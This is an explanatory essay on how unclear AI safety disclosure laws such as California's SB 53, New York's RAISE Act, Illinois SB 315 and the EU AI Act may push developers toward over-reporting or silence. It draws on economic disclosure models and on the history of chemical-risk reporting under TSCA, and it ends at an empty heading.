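# Does regulatory ambiguity make AI developers disclose more or less about safety?

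## What AI developers are asked to disclose, and where the rules are unclear

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about their models' safety. In some places they must also report serious incidents to a government office. Nearly all of this was voluntary in Europe and the United States until August 2025, when European Union rules began to apply. California's law took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. These laws combine precise triggers, such as an amount of computing power, with open-ended phrases, such as "substantially modified" and "reasonable under the circumstances", and developers often cannot tell in advance what those phrases require.

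That uncertainty could reasonably lead a cautious company to disclose either more about safety or less. If it fears that its own statements or findings could be used against it, it may write less or investigate less, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A company more worried about being penalized for silence may report everything that could conceivably count, including much that does not matter. This is precautionary over-reporting. Regulators of chemicals, drugs and securities have decades of experience with unclear reporting duties, but the AI record is short. California's law, the oldest of the American ones, has been in force for eleven months.

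### Cards, frameworks and incident reports

A model card or system card describes a model's abilities, tests, risks and limits, and the developer usually publishes it on the day of release. System cards usually also cover the safeguards around the model. Outside researchers, business customers and journalists read both kinds. Developers published these cards before any law required such disclosure. California now requires a "transparency report" with each new frontier model. Developers can include the required items in their cards, and the state encourages but does not require further disclosure.

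A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. For instance, it describes which abilities the developer would treat as dangerous and what it would do if a model had them. Developers first published frameworks voluntarily. California's legislators wrote in their findings that the major developers had already made them common practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Anyone can read a framework on the company's website, including a state attorney general checking whether the company followed it.

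Far fewer people see incident reports. A developer sends one to a government office after something has gone wrong, and California, New York and Illinois exempt these reports from their public records laws. CalMatters (2025), a news outlet, reported that California would share its reports with legislators and the governor, possibly after redacting what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly summary that combines and anonymises the details.

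### The laws in December 2026

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, classifies companies by the computing used to train their models and by their revenue. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimated that the law covers about five to eight companies.

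Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework and comply with it. Their transparency reports must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the framework requires and the results. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human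 oversight, or a model evading control. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, copy most of this. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these two laws and California's as sharing one core template. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for an incident report, and both raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. New York requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. According to METR, an organisation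 that evaluates AI models, the audit will check whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

| Law | Whom it covers | Dates | Deadline for incident reports | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Attorney General |
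| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | In force from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions both ways | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code of Practice) | European AI Office |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

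The EU's AI Act states its duties for the most powerful models in general terms, and a separate Code of Practice for general-purpose models details one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show compliance in other ways. The Code also requires less public disclosure than California does. Developers send their frameworks and model reports to the European AI Office, but they must publish summaries only to the extent needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

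### Unclear scope, unclear liability

Some of the ambiguity in these laws is about scope, meaning whether a developer must report a given fact or event at all. Suppose a developer releases a model with a full transparency report, then replaces it with a retrained version that writes better code, under the same name. SB 53 requires a new report if the model has been "substantially modified", but does not define that phrase. Instead, it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models and in good faith reach different conclusions. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million does not need a framework, so it does not have to state any test.

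Ambiguity of liability is uncertainty about how a regulator or court will treat what a company has already said or reported. For example, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for the danger of losing control of a model. Anyone can check whether an assessment has been published, but it is unclear whether a missing one counts as failing to comply with the company's own framework, and how severe a violation that would be. A court can settle this only if the Attorney General sues. This uncertainty gives developers a reason to put fewer promises in their next frameworks.

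Developers face the same uncertainty when they state opinions. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that calls a risk low cannot be certain that this exception will protect it after an accident. The act also does not rule out follow-on liability, meaning lawsuits or penalties that use a company's own disclosure as evidence against it. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it leaves rights and remedies under other laws intact and contains no safe harbour, meaning a provision that reduces a company's punishment for what it reports.

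Weak enforcement is a different problem from unclear rules, although both can keep a company quiet and outsiders may not be able to tell them apart. SB 53 clearly requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause applies only to large ones. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million that conceals an incident breaks the rule but faces no civil penalty under the act. For the smallest company subject to the clause, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, though fines for several violations could add up. If a company is silent because the penalty is small or absent, better definitions will not make it report. Higher fines might, but where the duty is unclear they could just as well produce a lot of defensive paperwork.

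A law can also be clear and still leave something out. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside SB 53, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, regarded its narrowness as a mistake. When a developer can be confident that an event falls outside the law's definition, the problem is a gap in coverage rather than ambiguity. Legislators can close the gap by widening the definition, but this may make it harder to tell which events the law covers.

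### Why lawmakers leave the wording open

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A bright-line rule has a trigger that anyone can check without judgment, such as a speed limit or the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A standard states the aim in general words, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", and leaves someone to judge afterwards whether the conduct met it. "Substantially modified" and New York's "in detail" are both standards.

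The usual argument for standards in AI is that the technology changes quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices while requiring them to disclose the evidence, which can then inform later laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, arguing that prescriptive rules cannot keep up with the technology.

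Politics also shaped California's law. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required a full shutdown capability and yearly outside audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called its successor, SB 53, "very light-touch". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final text also dropped requirements to disclose testing and removed the Attorney General's power to update the law's key definitions. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them, which makes the definitions slow to fix. New York gave its new office within the Department of Financial Services a general power to write regulations under the state's act, so the office could define a vague phrase without another legislative vote.

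Open-ended wording causes problems even when everyone acts in good faith. Developers have to guess what a judge will later consider adequate. Readers cannot easily compare two frameworks when each developer sets its own thresholds, and a company worried about liability will be inclined to commit to very little in writing. Brookings lists whether transparency reports will "drift toward boilerplate" among the open questions about SB 53.

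Brookings notes a concern that companies will avoid the law's numerical thresholds by staying just under 10²⁶ operations or structuring their business to keep revenue below the limit. Thresholds can also become outdated, so the Department of Technology must review the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

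The EU combines a fixed threshold with discretion. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a starting presumption, and the AI Office may exempt a model above it or include one below it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs has a clearer idea of what will satisfy the regulator. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, quote European Commission guidelines under which companies outside the Code should explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, and may receive more requests for information.

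### Counting reports, reading them, and asking who looked

The simplest measure of disclosure is the number of reports, but it is easy to misread because a company can double its count by reporting trivia. Official figures on AI incidents will probably have this problem for some time, because the yearly state summaries will contain only anonymised totals and similar aggregate information.

A better measure is how informative the reports are, meaning how much they change what a competent reader believes about a risk. Some items that satisfy SB 53's transparency report requirements are unlikely to do this, such as the model's release date, the languages it supports and the developer's web address. Others, such as the results of a test for help with biological weapons, could change a reader's mind a good deal if the summary includes enough about the method to show how hard the testers tried.

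The hardest thing to observe is whether a company looked for problems at all. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a developer "discovers" an incident, so it may never start for a developer that monitors its models poorly. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to put off a conclusion, but it doesn't help if nobody gathered the facts. The duty to summarise "any assessment" of risks from internal use is similarly weak, because a developer that carries out few assessments has few to summarise. Developers' own frameworks can partly remedy this. On METR's reading, the Illinois law requires developers to publish the results of the risk assessments their frameworks call for, which in effect obliges them to carry those assessments out. How thoroughly a developer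 must look for problems therefore depends partly on what its framework commits it to.

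## Why an unclear rule can push disclosure either way

A company that finds a safety problem has to decide whether to report it. If it cares only about money, it should report when:

*chance that the event counts as reportable × chance that the regulator discovers silence × penalty > cost of reporting*

The cost of reporting includes staff time, legal advice and follow-on liability. The company can estimate that liability by multiplying the chance that its report leads to a lawsuit by what the lawsuit would cost.

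Ambiguity about scope affects the first term, the chance that the rule applies. Under a bright-line rule that chance is either zero or 100%, while under a vague rule it can be anything in between. Ambiguity about liability affects the cost of reporting, because the company does not know how a court will treat what it reports. The chance of discovery and the size of the penalty depend on enforcement rather than on how clear the rule is.

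### A worked example

Suppose the penalty for failing to report an event is $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation, and the regulator discovers one in ten such failures. Failing to report an event that definitely counts then costs a developer $100,000 on average. If there is only a 30% chance that the event counts, the average cost falls to $30,000. If a report costs $5,000 to prepare and carries no other risk, it is worth filing once the chance that the law requires it exceeds 5%.

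A company in this position will over-report. If it has 100 doubtful events, each with a 10% chance of being reportable, it will file 100 reports, but the law will cover only about ten of those events. A clear definition would let it report only those ten.

If there is also a 1% risk that a report contributes to a $20 million lawsuit, the expected cost of filing rises by $200,000, while silence never costs more than $100,000. The report is therefore never worth filing, even under a completely clear duty. A lawsuit risk of 0.25% adds only $50,000, which changes the result again.

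| Risk that a report feeds a $20 million lawsuit | Expected cost of filing | Company files when the chance of a duty exceeds | Reports on the 100 events, vague rule | Reports on the 100 events, clear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | 5% | 100 | About 10 |
| 0.25% | $55,000 | 55% | 0 | About 10 |
| 1% | $205,000 | Never | 0 | 0 |

A clearer rule therefore prevents over-reporting more readily than it prevents silence. Companies over-report because they are unsure what they must report, and they can stop once they know. A company may also stay silent because it is unsure, and a better definition will then lead it to report, as it does at the 0.25% risk. But a better definition won't lead a company to report if it already understands its duty and fears the lawsuit more than the fine.

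The example assumes that silence never leads to a lawsuit, which is often wrong. If a regulator or journalist uncovers the problem later, injured people may sue anyway, and the concealment may count against the company. Suppose a concealed problem, once discovered, has a 10% chance of leading to the same $20 million lawsuit. Staying silent then carries $200,000 of expected liability (10% × 10% × $20 million), exactly as much as filing does, so the company is back to filing at 5%. If the chance of a lawsuit after discovery is 20%, the company should report everything, including events that it is sure the law does not cover. The decision depends on how much more liability a company faces if it speaks than if it stays silent, which companies and their lawyers can only guess at.

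Other assumptions are also questionable, but harder to quantify. A report may draw the regulator's attention to related problems. A small company may be unable to survive a $20 million judgment and so give it far more weight than its average cost would suggest. Some managers will report because they think it is right.

### How much to disclose

A yes-or-no model is too simple for the many duties that concern how much to disclose, such as New York's requirement to describe safety practices "in detail". Calfee and Craswell (1985) analysed this kind of choice in general terms in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, and Craswell and Calfee (1986) returned to the subject in a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. Their 1985 example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway chooses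 how much risk to run before a court decides how much was permissible. If the railway exceeded that level, it pays for all the damage.

Uncertainty affects the railway in two opposite ways. It might escape liability even if it is careless, so it has less reason to take care. But each extra precaution also lowers the chance that it will have to pay anything at all, which is a reason to take more care than the law really requires. Calfee and Craswell express the balance as

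[1 − F(x\*)] · L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) · L(x\*)

where x\* is the level of risk that is best for society, L is the expected damage at that level and L′ is how fast damage rises with risk. F is the chance that a court will find the railway liable, and F′ is how fast that chance rises. If the result is positive, the railway takes too little care. If it is negative, the railway takes too much.

An unclear standard can lengthen a developer's safety report if it is slightly vague but shorten it if it is very vague, so the direction depends partly on the degree of vagueness. Suppose a developer could add another test summary to its report for $20,000, and an inadequate report brings a fixed fine of $1 million. If the developer has a fairly good idea of what the regulator wants, the summary might cut its chance of a fine from 30% to 27%. That lowers the expected fine by $30,000, so the developer includes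 the summary. If the standard is so vague that the summary cuts the chance only to 29%, the expected fine falls by $10,000 and the developer leaves the summary out.

The effect of uncertainty also depends on how the penalty is set. Calfee and Craswell also considered a rule under which a violator pays only for the harm beyond the permitted level, so a tiny violation costs almost nothing. That removes the reason for extra care, so uncertainty can only lead to too little compliance. SB 53's penalties depend on the severity of the violation. If California's Attorney General seeks only a very small penalty when a company falls slightly short, companies are more likely to respond to the law's vague phrases by disclosing too little than by padding their reports.

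Calfee and Craswell showed that when companies are unsure what standard a court will apply, they will usually take too much care, even if the range of possible standards is centred on the right one. Companies that dislike risk will take even more. The main exception is an activity for which the best level of risk is close to zero. The expected damage at that level is small, so the company gains little by making its liability less likely.

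Companies tend to dislike vague standards whichever way they respond. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a company gains little by adjusting its compliance to greater uncertainty and is harmed much more by the greater chance of a regulator's disapproval. They think this is why large corporations lobby for clear rules, even accepting less favourable ones to get them. In their 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they say the harm arises when enforcement is targeted, meaning that larger departures from the law are more likely to bring a case. A company's request for clarity is therefore weak evidence that it wants to disclose more.

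### Why silence should look like bad news

Companies also disclose information to please customers and investors, and a classic argument holds that this pressure alone should lead them to disclose everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but may not lie, and anyone can count the apples after the sale. A buyer who sees no label should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label promises at least six, there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have gained by saying so. The seller therefore states the true number, knowing that buyers will otherwise assume the worst.

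Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. If this result held for AI developers, the wording of disclosure laws would hardly matter, because developers with good test results would publish them and everyone would correctly infer that the others had worse results.

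Both economists stated conditions that AI developers often do not meet. Grossman required claims that outsiders can easily check. A diamond's weight qualifies, but a doctor's claim to be the best in the world does not. A developer's statement that its safeguards are strong would not qualify either. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. He also examined a case where the buyer can take in only a few of the facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst fact reported. A busy reader of a 200-page system card is in a similar position, except that the developer may not have put the most important facts first.

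### Giving a silent company the benefit of the doubt

The argument fails more seriously when outsiders do not know whether the company has any information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but would not harm its business. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied investors who cannot tell whether a silent manager is ignorant or hiding something. In that situation, managers disclose some of what they know and withhold the rest. Duke University's lecture notes on this literature, *Disclosure models* (2025), describe investors as giving managers the "benefit of doubt".

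A company can safely withhold more bad news when it is more plausible that the company doesn't know it. Grossman's example of sellers labelling boxes of apples can illustrate this. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and half of all sellers have never counted theirs. Buyers can no longer assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because it may be uncounted, and uncounted boxes hold 50 apples on average. Sellers who have counted will leave their boxes unlabelled if they hold fewer than about 41 apples, and these boxes hold about 21 on average. Unlabelled boxes of both kinds together average about 41 apples, which is what buyers will pay for, so a seller with fewer gains by keeping quiet. If only 1% of sellers have never counted, the cutoff falls to about nine.

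A vague rule gives outsiders one more innocent explanation for a developer's silence. A developer that publishes nothing about a danger may have found something bad, never tested for it, or concluded in good faith that the law did not require a report. A law could make silence much harder to excuse by requiring every developer to state whether it ran a given test, even if the results stayed private.

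The Duke notes point out that the cost of disclosure has a similar effect. If disclosure is costly, a manager with moderately good news may stay silent, so silence no longer implies the worst. Follow-on liability is one such cost. Outsiders may still detect some concealment later. Jung and Kwon suggest watching what managers do when investors learn bad news from another source. A manager who then releases information showing that things are better than feared probably had it all along.

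### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

So far, chance has determined whether the company has the information. In practice, the company often chooses whether to find out, and a duty to disclose can change that choice. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) is an early treatment of testing and disclosure as linked decisions.

Suppose a safety test costs $50,000 and has an 80% chance of a good result, which would bring in $200,000 of extra profit. A bad result would reduce profit by $1 million if customers learned of it. A company that must publish either result can expect to lose $90,000 by testing, so it does not test. If the company may withhold a bad result, it can expect to gain $110,000, provided that customers assume it published nothing because it had not run the test. It therefore runs the test, and if the result is bad, it learns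 of the problem and can work on it.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) examines this trade-off for companies that sell risky products. For any given amount of knowledge, mandatory disclosure is better because consumers can use the information. But companies learn more about their products when they are allowed to withhold bad findings, so voluntary disclosure can be better overall. Which rule is better depends on how much extra testing companies do under voluntary disclosure and how much consumers lose when companies hide the results.

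The trade-off also depends on when companies are liable for the harm itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) found the same trade-off when companies are liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to pay less for a riskier product, so the company has no reason to hide the risk. This reasoning is unlikely to hold for the catastrophes that AI laws address, because no company could compensate all the victims.

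The duty discourages testing because it covers only what a company knows, and clearer wording can make this worse. A developer that is certain it must report any bad finding has more reason not to look than one that thinks it could probably keep the finding to itself. Lawmakers can require the test as well as the report. They can also punish the harm or the missing report regardless of what the company knew, as happens to banks in the next model.

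### Crying wolf

Banks in the United States must tell the government about customers who may be laundering money. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) describes two kinds of report. Banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, a bright-line rule that launderers avoid by splitting their deposits into smaller ones. Since 1996, banks have therefore also filed suspicious activity reports on anything they consider suspicious. Regulators deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not learn the limits and banks would have to keep studying how laundering works. Regulators fine banks for failing to report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

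Takáts's model has one bank, one transfer and one government agency. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the money is dirty. It then decides whether to report the transfer. It cannot pass on everything it knows about the customer, so the agency learns only whether the bank filed a report. If the agency later proves laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine, even if it did not monitor the transfer.

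Suppose one transfer in ten is laundering and the bank's signal is right 80% of the time. If the bank reports only transfers that look suspicious, a reported transfer has a 31% chance of being laundering and an unreported one has a chance of less than 3%, so the agency knows where to look. If the bank reports every transfer, each has a 10% chance, which is what the agency would have assumed with no reports.

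The size of the fine determines which of these happens. If monitoring and reporting cost $100 each and the agency investigates 1% of unreported transfers, Takáts's formulas give a workable range of fines from about $157,500 to $370,000. A smaller fine will not reliably make the bank pay for monitoring. Above $370,000, the bank reports even transfers that look innocent, because the small chance of being wrong is too expensive. Very high fines then lead to no more prosecutions than no fines.

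This is the decision rule from the start of the section, except that the bank's doubt is about the facts. Even if the law defined laundering perfectly, the bank could not be sure what its customer was doing. A developer investigating strange behaviour by a model may face the same difficulty, and no statutory definition will remove it.

Takáts proposes lower fines, a fine-free period for banks with a good reporting record, and even a fee for each report, which would discourage banks from filing useless ones. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more serious crimes harder, which already puts more pressure on the bank. That conclusion depends on the agency having enough staff to investigate, and the new AI offices may not have enough.

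His evidence comes from American figures up to 2004. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects the reports, raised its fines for failing to file from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks and similar institutions filed about 20,000 more reports each year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 more each year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering were steady. In 2005 the network complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious.

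These figures fit the model but do not prove it. National totals cannot separate the effect of fines from other changes after the attacks of 11 September 2001, including changes in prosecutors' priorities. The decline in prosecutions also began before the steepest increase in the network's fines. The definition of suspicion was vague throughout, while the penalty changed, so the growth in reports is better evidence about heavy fines under a vague rule than about vagueness itself.

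*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares how reporting changed at Italian banks that were inspected and those that were not. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure on banks helps until it becomes excessive, and suggests that Italian banks had not reached that point.

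### Predictions for the cases

If failing to report is risky and reporting is easy, a vague rule about when to report should produce many useless reports, and a clearer rule should reduce their number without losing the important ones. Drug companies' safety reports can test this prediction. If a report can be used in a lawsuit, clearer wording should do little to increase disclosure until something also makes disclosure safer, which company forecasts can help test. Lower penalties should also encourage companies to report their own environmental violations, but mostly minor ones, where admitting the violation has few consequences.

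When a rule is vague, it is harder to tell why a company did not report something. If chemical companies failed to report a "substantial risk" because they did not understand the phrase, they should have reported more once they received guidance. If they instead responded to a change in penalties, that would suggest enforcement was the reason. Public companies hit by a cyberattack have to decide quickly whether investors would consider it important. They can protect themselves against both a fine and a lawsuit by filing early and saying very little, so the number of filings should grow faster than the amount of useful information in them.

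The models imply that AI developers will leave the most out of model cards where outsiders cannot tell whether anyone ran a test. They also imply that developers will make fewer firm promises in their safety frameworks once a state can enforce them, and that incident reports will come disproportionately from the developers that monitor their AI systems best, unless the law also requires the others to look for incidents.

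## Chemical companies and the duty to report "substantial risk"

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), in force since 1 January 1977, applies to anyone in the United States who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. They must "immediately inform" the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents "a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment". The only exception is when they know that EPA already has the information.

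Congress doubted that the industry would volunteer bad news. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson, 1994) traces the reporting duty to evidence that asbestos companies had kept health findings secret. It also mentions a large release of the pesticide kepone into Chesapeake Bay, which became known only after it had severely damaged aquatic life.

### A duty without regulations

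Section 8(e) of TSCA applied to almost every industrial chemical from the day the act took effect, while some of the act's other reporting duties apply only to chemicals that EPA has named in a regulation. EPA has never issued regulations to define Section 8(e). Until the agency published a final policy statement in March 1978, companies largely had to work out for themselves what "substantial risk" meant.

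EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991) explains how the agency applies that statement. A company should consider how serious an effect is and how likely it is to occur. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure the company needs before it reports. If a chemical causes cancer or birth defects in animals, the company should report even if the chemical is still in development. If it only irritates the skin, the company usually need not report. It should never wait for proof, carry out a full risk assessment or weigh the product's economic benefits before reporting.

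A company counts as having obtained information as soon as any employee who can appreciate its significance obtains it. The company does not have to search its files, but EPA does not accept negligence or deliberate avoidance as an excuse. Old findings can also count, and Hathaway and colleagues give the example of a toxicologist who finds a memorandum from before 1977 describing severe health effects while clearing out files. The company may then have to report it within EPA's deadline, which was 15 working days until 2003 and is now 30 calendar days.

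In the early 1990s a violation could cost up to $25,000 a day, and a knowing violation could also bring up to a year in prison. Officers and employees were personally liable unless their company had an internal procedure for passing findings upwards. Under that procedure, the company had to tell an employee who raised a finding whether it had reported the finding to EPA and, if not, that the employee had a legal right to report it directly. This made it harder for a manager to suppress a finding.

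### The argument over discounted findings

In February 1991 EPA complained publicly that some companies were withholding serious findings on the basis of "weight-of-the-evidence" assessments, which consider all the available studies together. If a new study finds extra tumours in rats but two earlier studies found none, a company's toxicologists may conclude that the chemical probably does not cause cancer, and the company may decide it has nothing to report. EPA said in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) that companies should consider such a study for immediate reporting, without further evaluation, and that assessing the overall risk was EPA's job.

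EPA took the same view of birth defects in animals when the chemical had also poisoned the mothers. Some companies discounted these defects because the mothers' illness might have caused them. EPA also rejected the argument that companies could ignore a chemical still in development because nobody was exposed to it.

Companies alleged that EPA had changed its reading of the law, making them liable for old studies they had seen no need to report. They also said the penalties were high enough to deter them from searching their files. EPA denied that its reading had changed.

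The wording of the act favours EPA's reading, because a study can reasonably support a conclusion without proving it. But the companies had some basis for theirs, since a scientist who wants to know whether one study supports a conclusion will normally look at the others. Hathaway and colleagues, who were practising lawyers, wrote that EPA and industry "had not shared a common understanding" of the duty. EPA's June 1991 guide also suggests that the duty was unclear. In it, EPA called the 1978 statement a "sound and adequate basis" for deciding what to report, but it also worked through case studies from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group that wanted clearer answers, and announced that it had suspended two parts of the statement.

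The complaint about penalties is separate. At $25,000 a day, a report 40 days late could already cost $1 million, and a study filed away in 1980 was more than ten years late. A company that searched its archives might find dozens of such studies. Clearer guidance would not have made the search more attractive, since it would have confirmed how much the company owed.

### What the audit programme charged

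EPA responded with a one-time Compliance Audit Program. A company that registered would review its files and hand over any study it should already have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study showing effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. In return, EPA would give up its other civil claims over the late reporting of those studies.

Under the agreement, a company that reviewed a study and held it back still faced the ordinary penalties if EPA later decided that the company should have reported it. EPA also warned companies outside the programme that it would actively pursue violations.

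A company with no human studies pays $996,000 for its first 166 studies. The 167th adds only $4,000, which brings the total to the $1 million cap, and every later study is free. If all the studies show effects in humans, the company reaches the cap at the 67th.

This changes what a company should do with studies that may or may not be reportable. The decision rule in the previous section compares the cost of filing with the expected penalty for not filing. If EPA would discover one in ten withheld studies and charge $1 million for each one that was reportable, paying $6,000 to submit a study is worthwhile once the chance that it is reportable exceeds 6%. Once the company reaches the cap, any chance is enough to justify submitting another study, leaving aside office costs and possible lawsuits.

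The cap can matter even to a company with no clear violations. A company might have 400 studies, each with a 3% chance of being reportable. Withholding one study costs $3,000 on average, so the company would not pay $6,000 to submit it. But withholding all 400 costs $1.2 million on average, while submitting them all costs $1 million because of the cap. The company would therefore send EPA all 400, including about 388 that the law does not cover. If it had 300 such studies, it would send none, because withholding them would cost $900,000 on average, less than the $1 million cap.

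Takáts, whose model of bank reporting appears in the previous section, suggested charging a fee for each report to discourage useless ones. EPA's $6,000 charge per report worked like that fee for small companies, which would never reach the cap. Companies with the largest archives paid nothing more for further reports once they reached the cap, which was when indiscriminate filing became most likely.

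EPA recognized some of this danger. In its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (April 1991), it said it did not want companies to see a "data dump" as their best course. It promised the reporting guide and agreed to review the trade group's case studies, but left the prices, the cap and the threat of full penalties unchanged.

The April changes also made it safer to take part. Under the original terms, a company agreed that each study it submitted was a violation of the act, which a plaintiff in a later lawsuit could have used against it. Under the new terms, it neither admitted nor denied this. EPA also agreed to count all of a company's submissions as a single prior violation if the company broke the rule again, a substantial benefit for a company with 200 late studies.

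In June EPA suspended its guidance on widespread environmental contamination and on contamination emergencies, because companies might misread it and report too much. Companies were to follow the statute's text alone until EPA wrote something more specific. A 1993 proposal was so vague that, according to Hathaway and colleagues, even contamination below the legal limit for drinking water could be reportable. EPA did not finish more specific guidance on widespread contamination until 2003.

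### Thousands of studies, and what EPA could do with them

About 125 companies registered for the programme. They had submitted "thousands of studies", according to Hathaway and colleagues, by the time the part covering toxicity studies closed in October 1992. EPA had received just over 1,250 initial notices in the previous fourteen years. By 1996 it had settled with 123 companies, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, which it prepared for a government review of the paperwork its rules create.

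It is much harder to say how many of these studies were informative. EPA used to publish a status report on each notice with a preliminary evaluation, and sometimes commented on whether the company had needed to file at all. In October 1990, less than a year before the audit began, it switched to summaries without the evaluation, so readers could no longer use its publications to tell serious warnings from defensive filings.

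EPA also had little capacity to act on what it received. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the agency was reviewing about 100 existing chemicals a year. At that rate, reviewing the roughly 16,000 it considered higher priorities would take about 160 years. In almost 18 years, EPA had regulated only nine chemicals under the act.

A report can be useful without leading to a regulation. EPA passed notices to the agencies responsible for workplace and consumer safety. Companies told EPA that their findings had led them to warn workers, change labels, alter manufacturing or stop making a chemical. These are examples, so they do not show how often such responses occurred.

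EPA later put the notices to better use. Each year between 2004 and 2016, it compared new notices with its own earlier reviews of the same chemicals to check whether its reviewers had predicted the hazard correctly. A notice that shows a prediction was wrong is clearly informative. EPA kept the results internal, but it told the American Chemistry Council (called the Chemical Manufacturers Association until 2000) that it intends to revive the exercise and will consider publishing summaries.

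### Sending the data without the label

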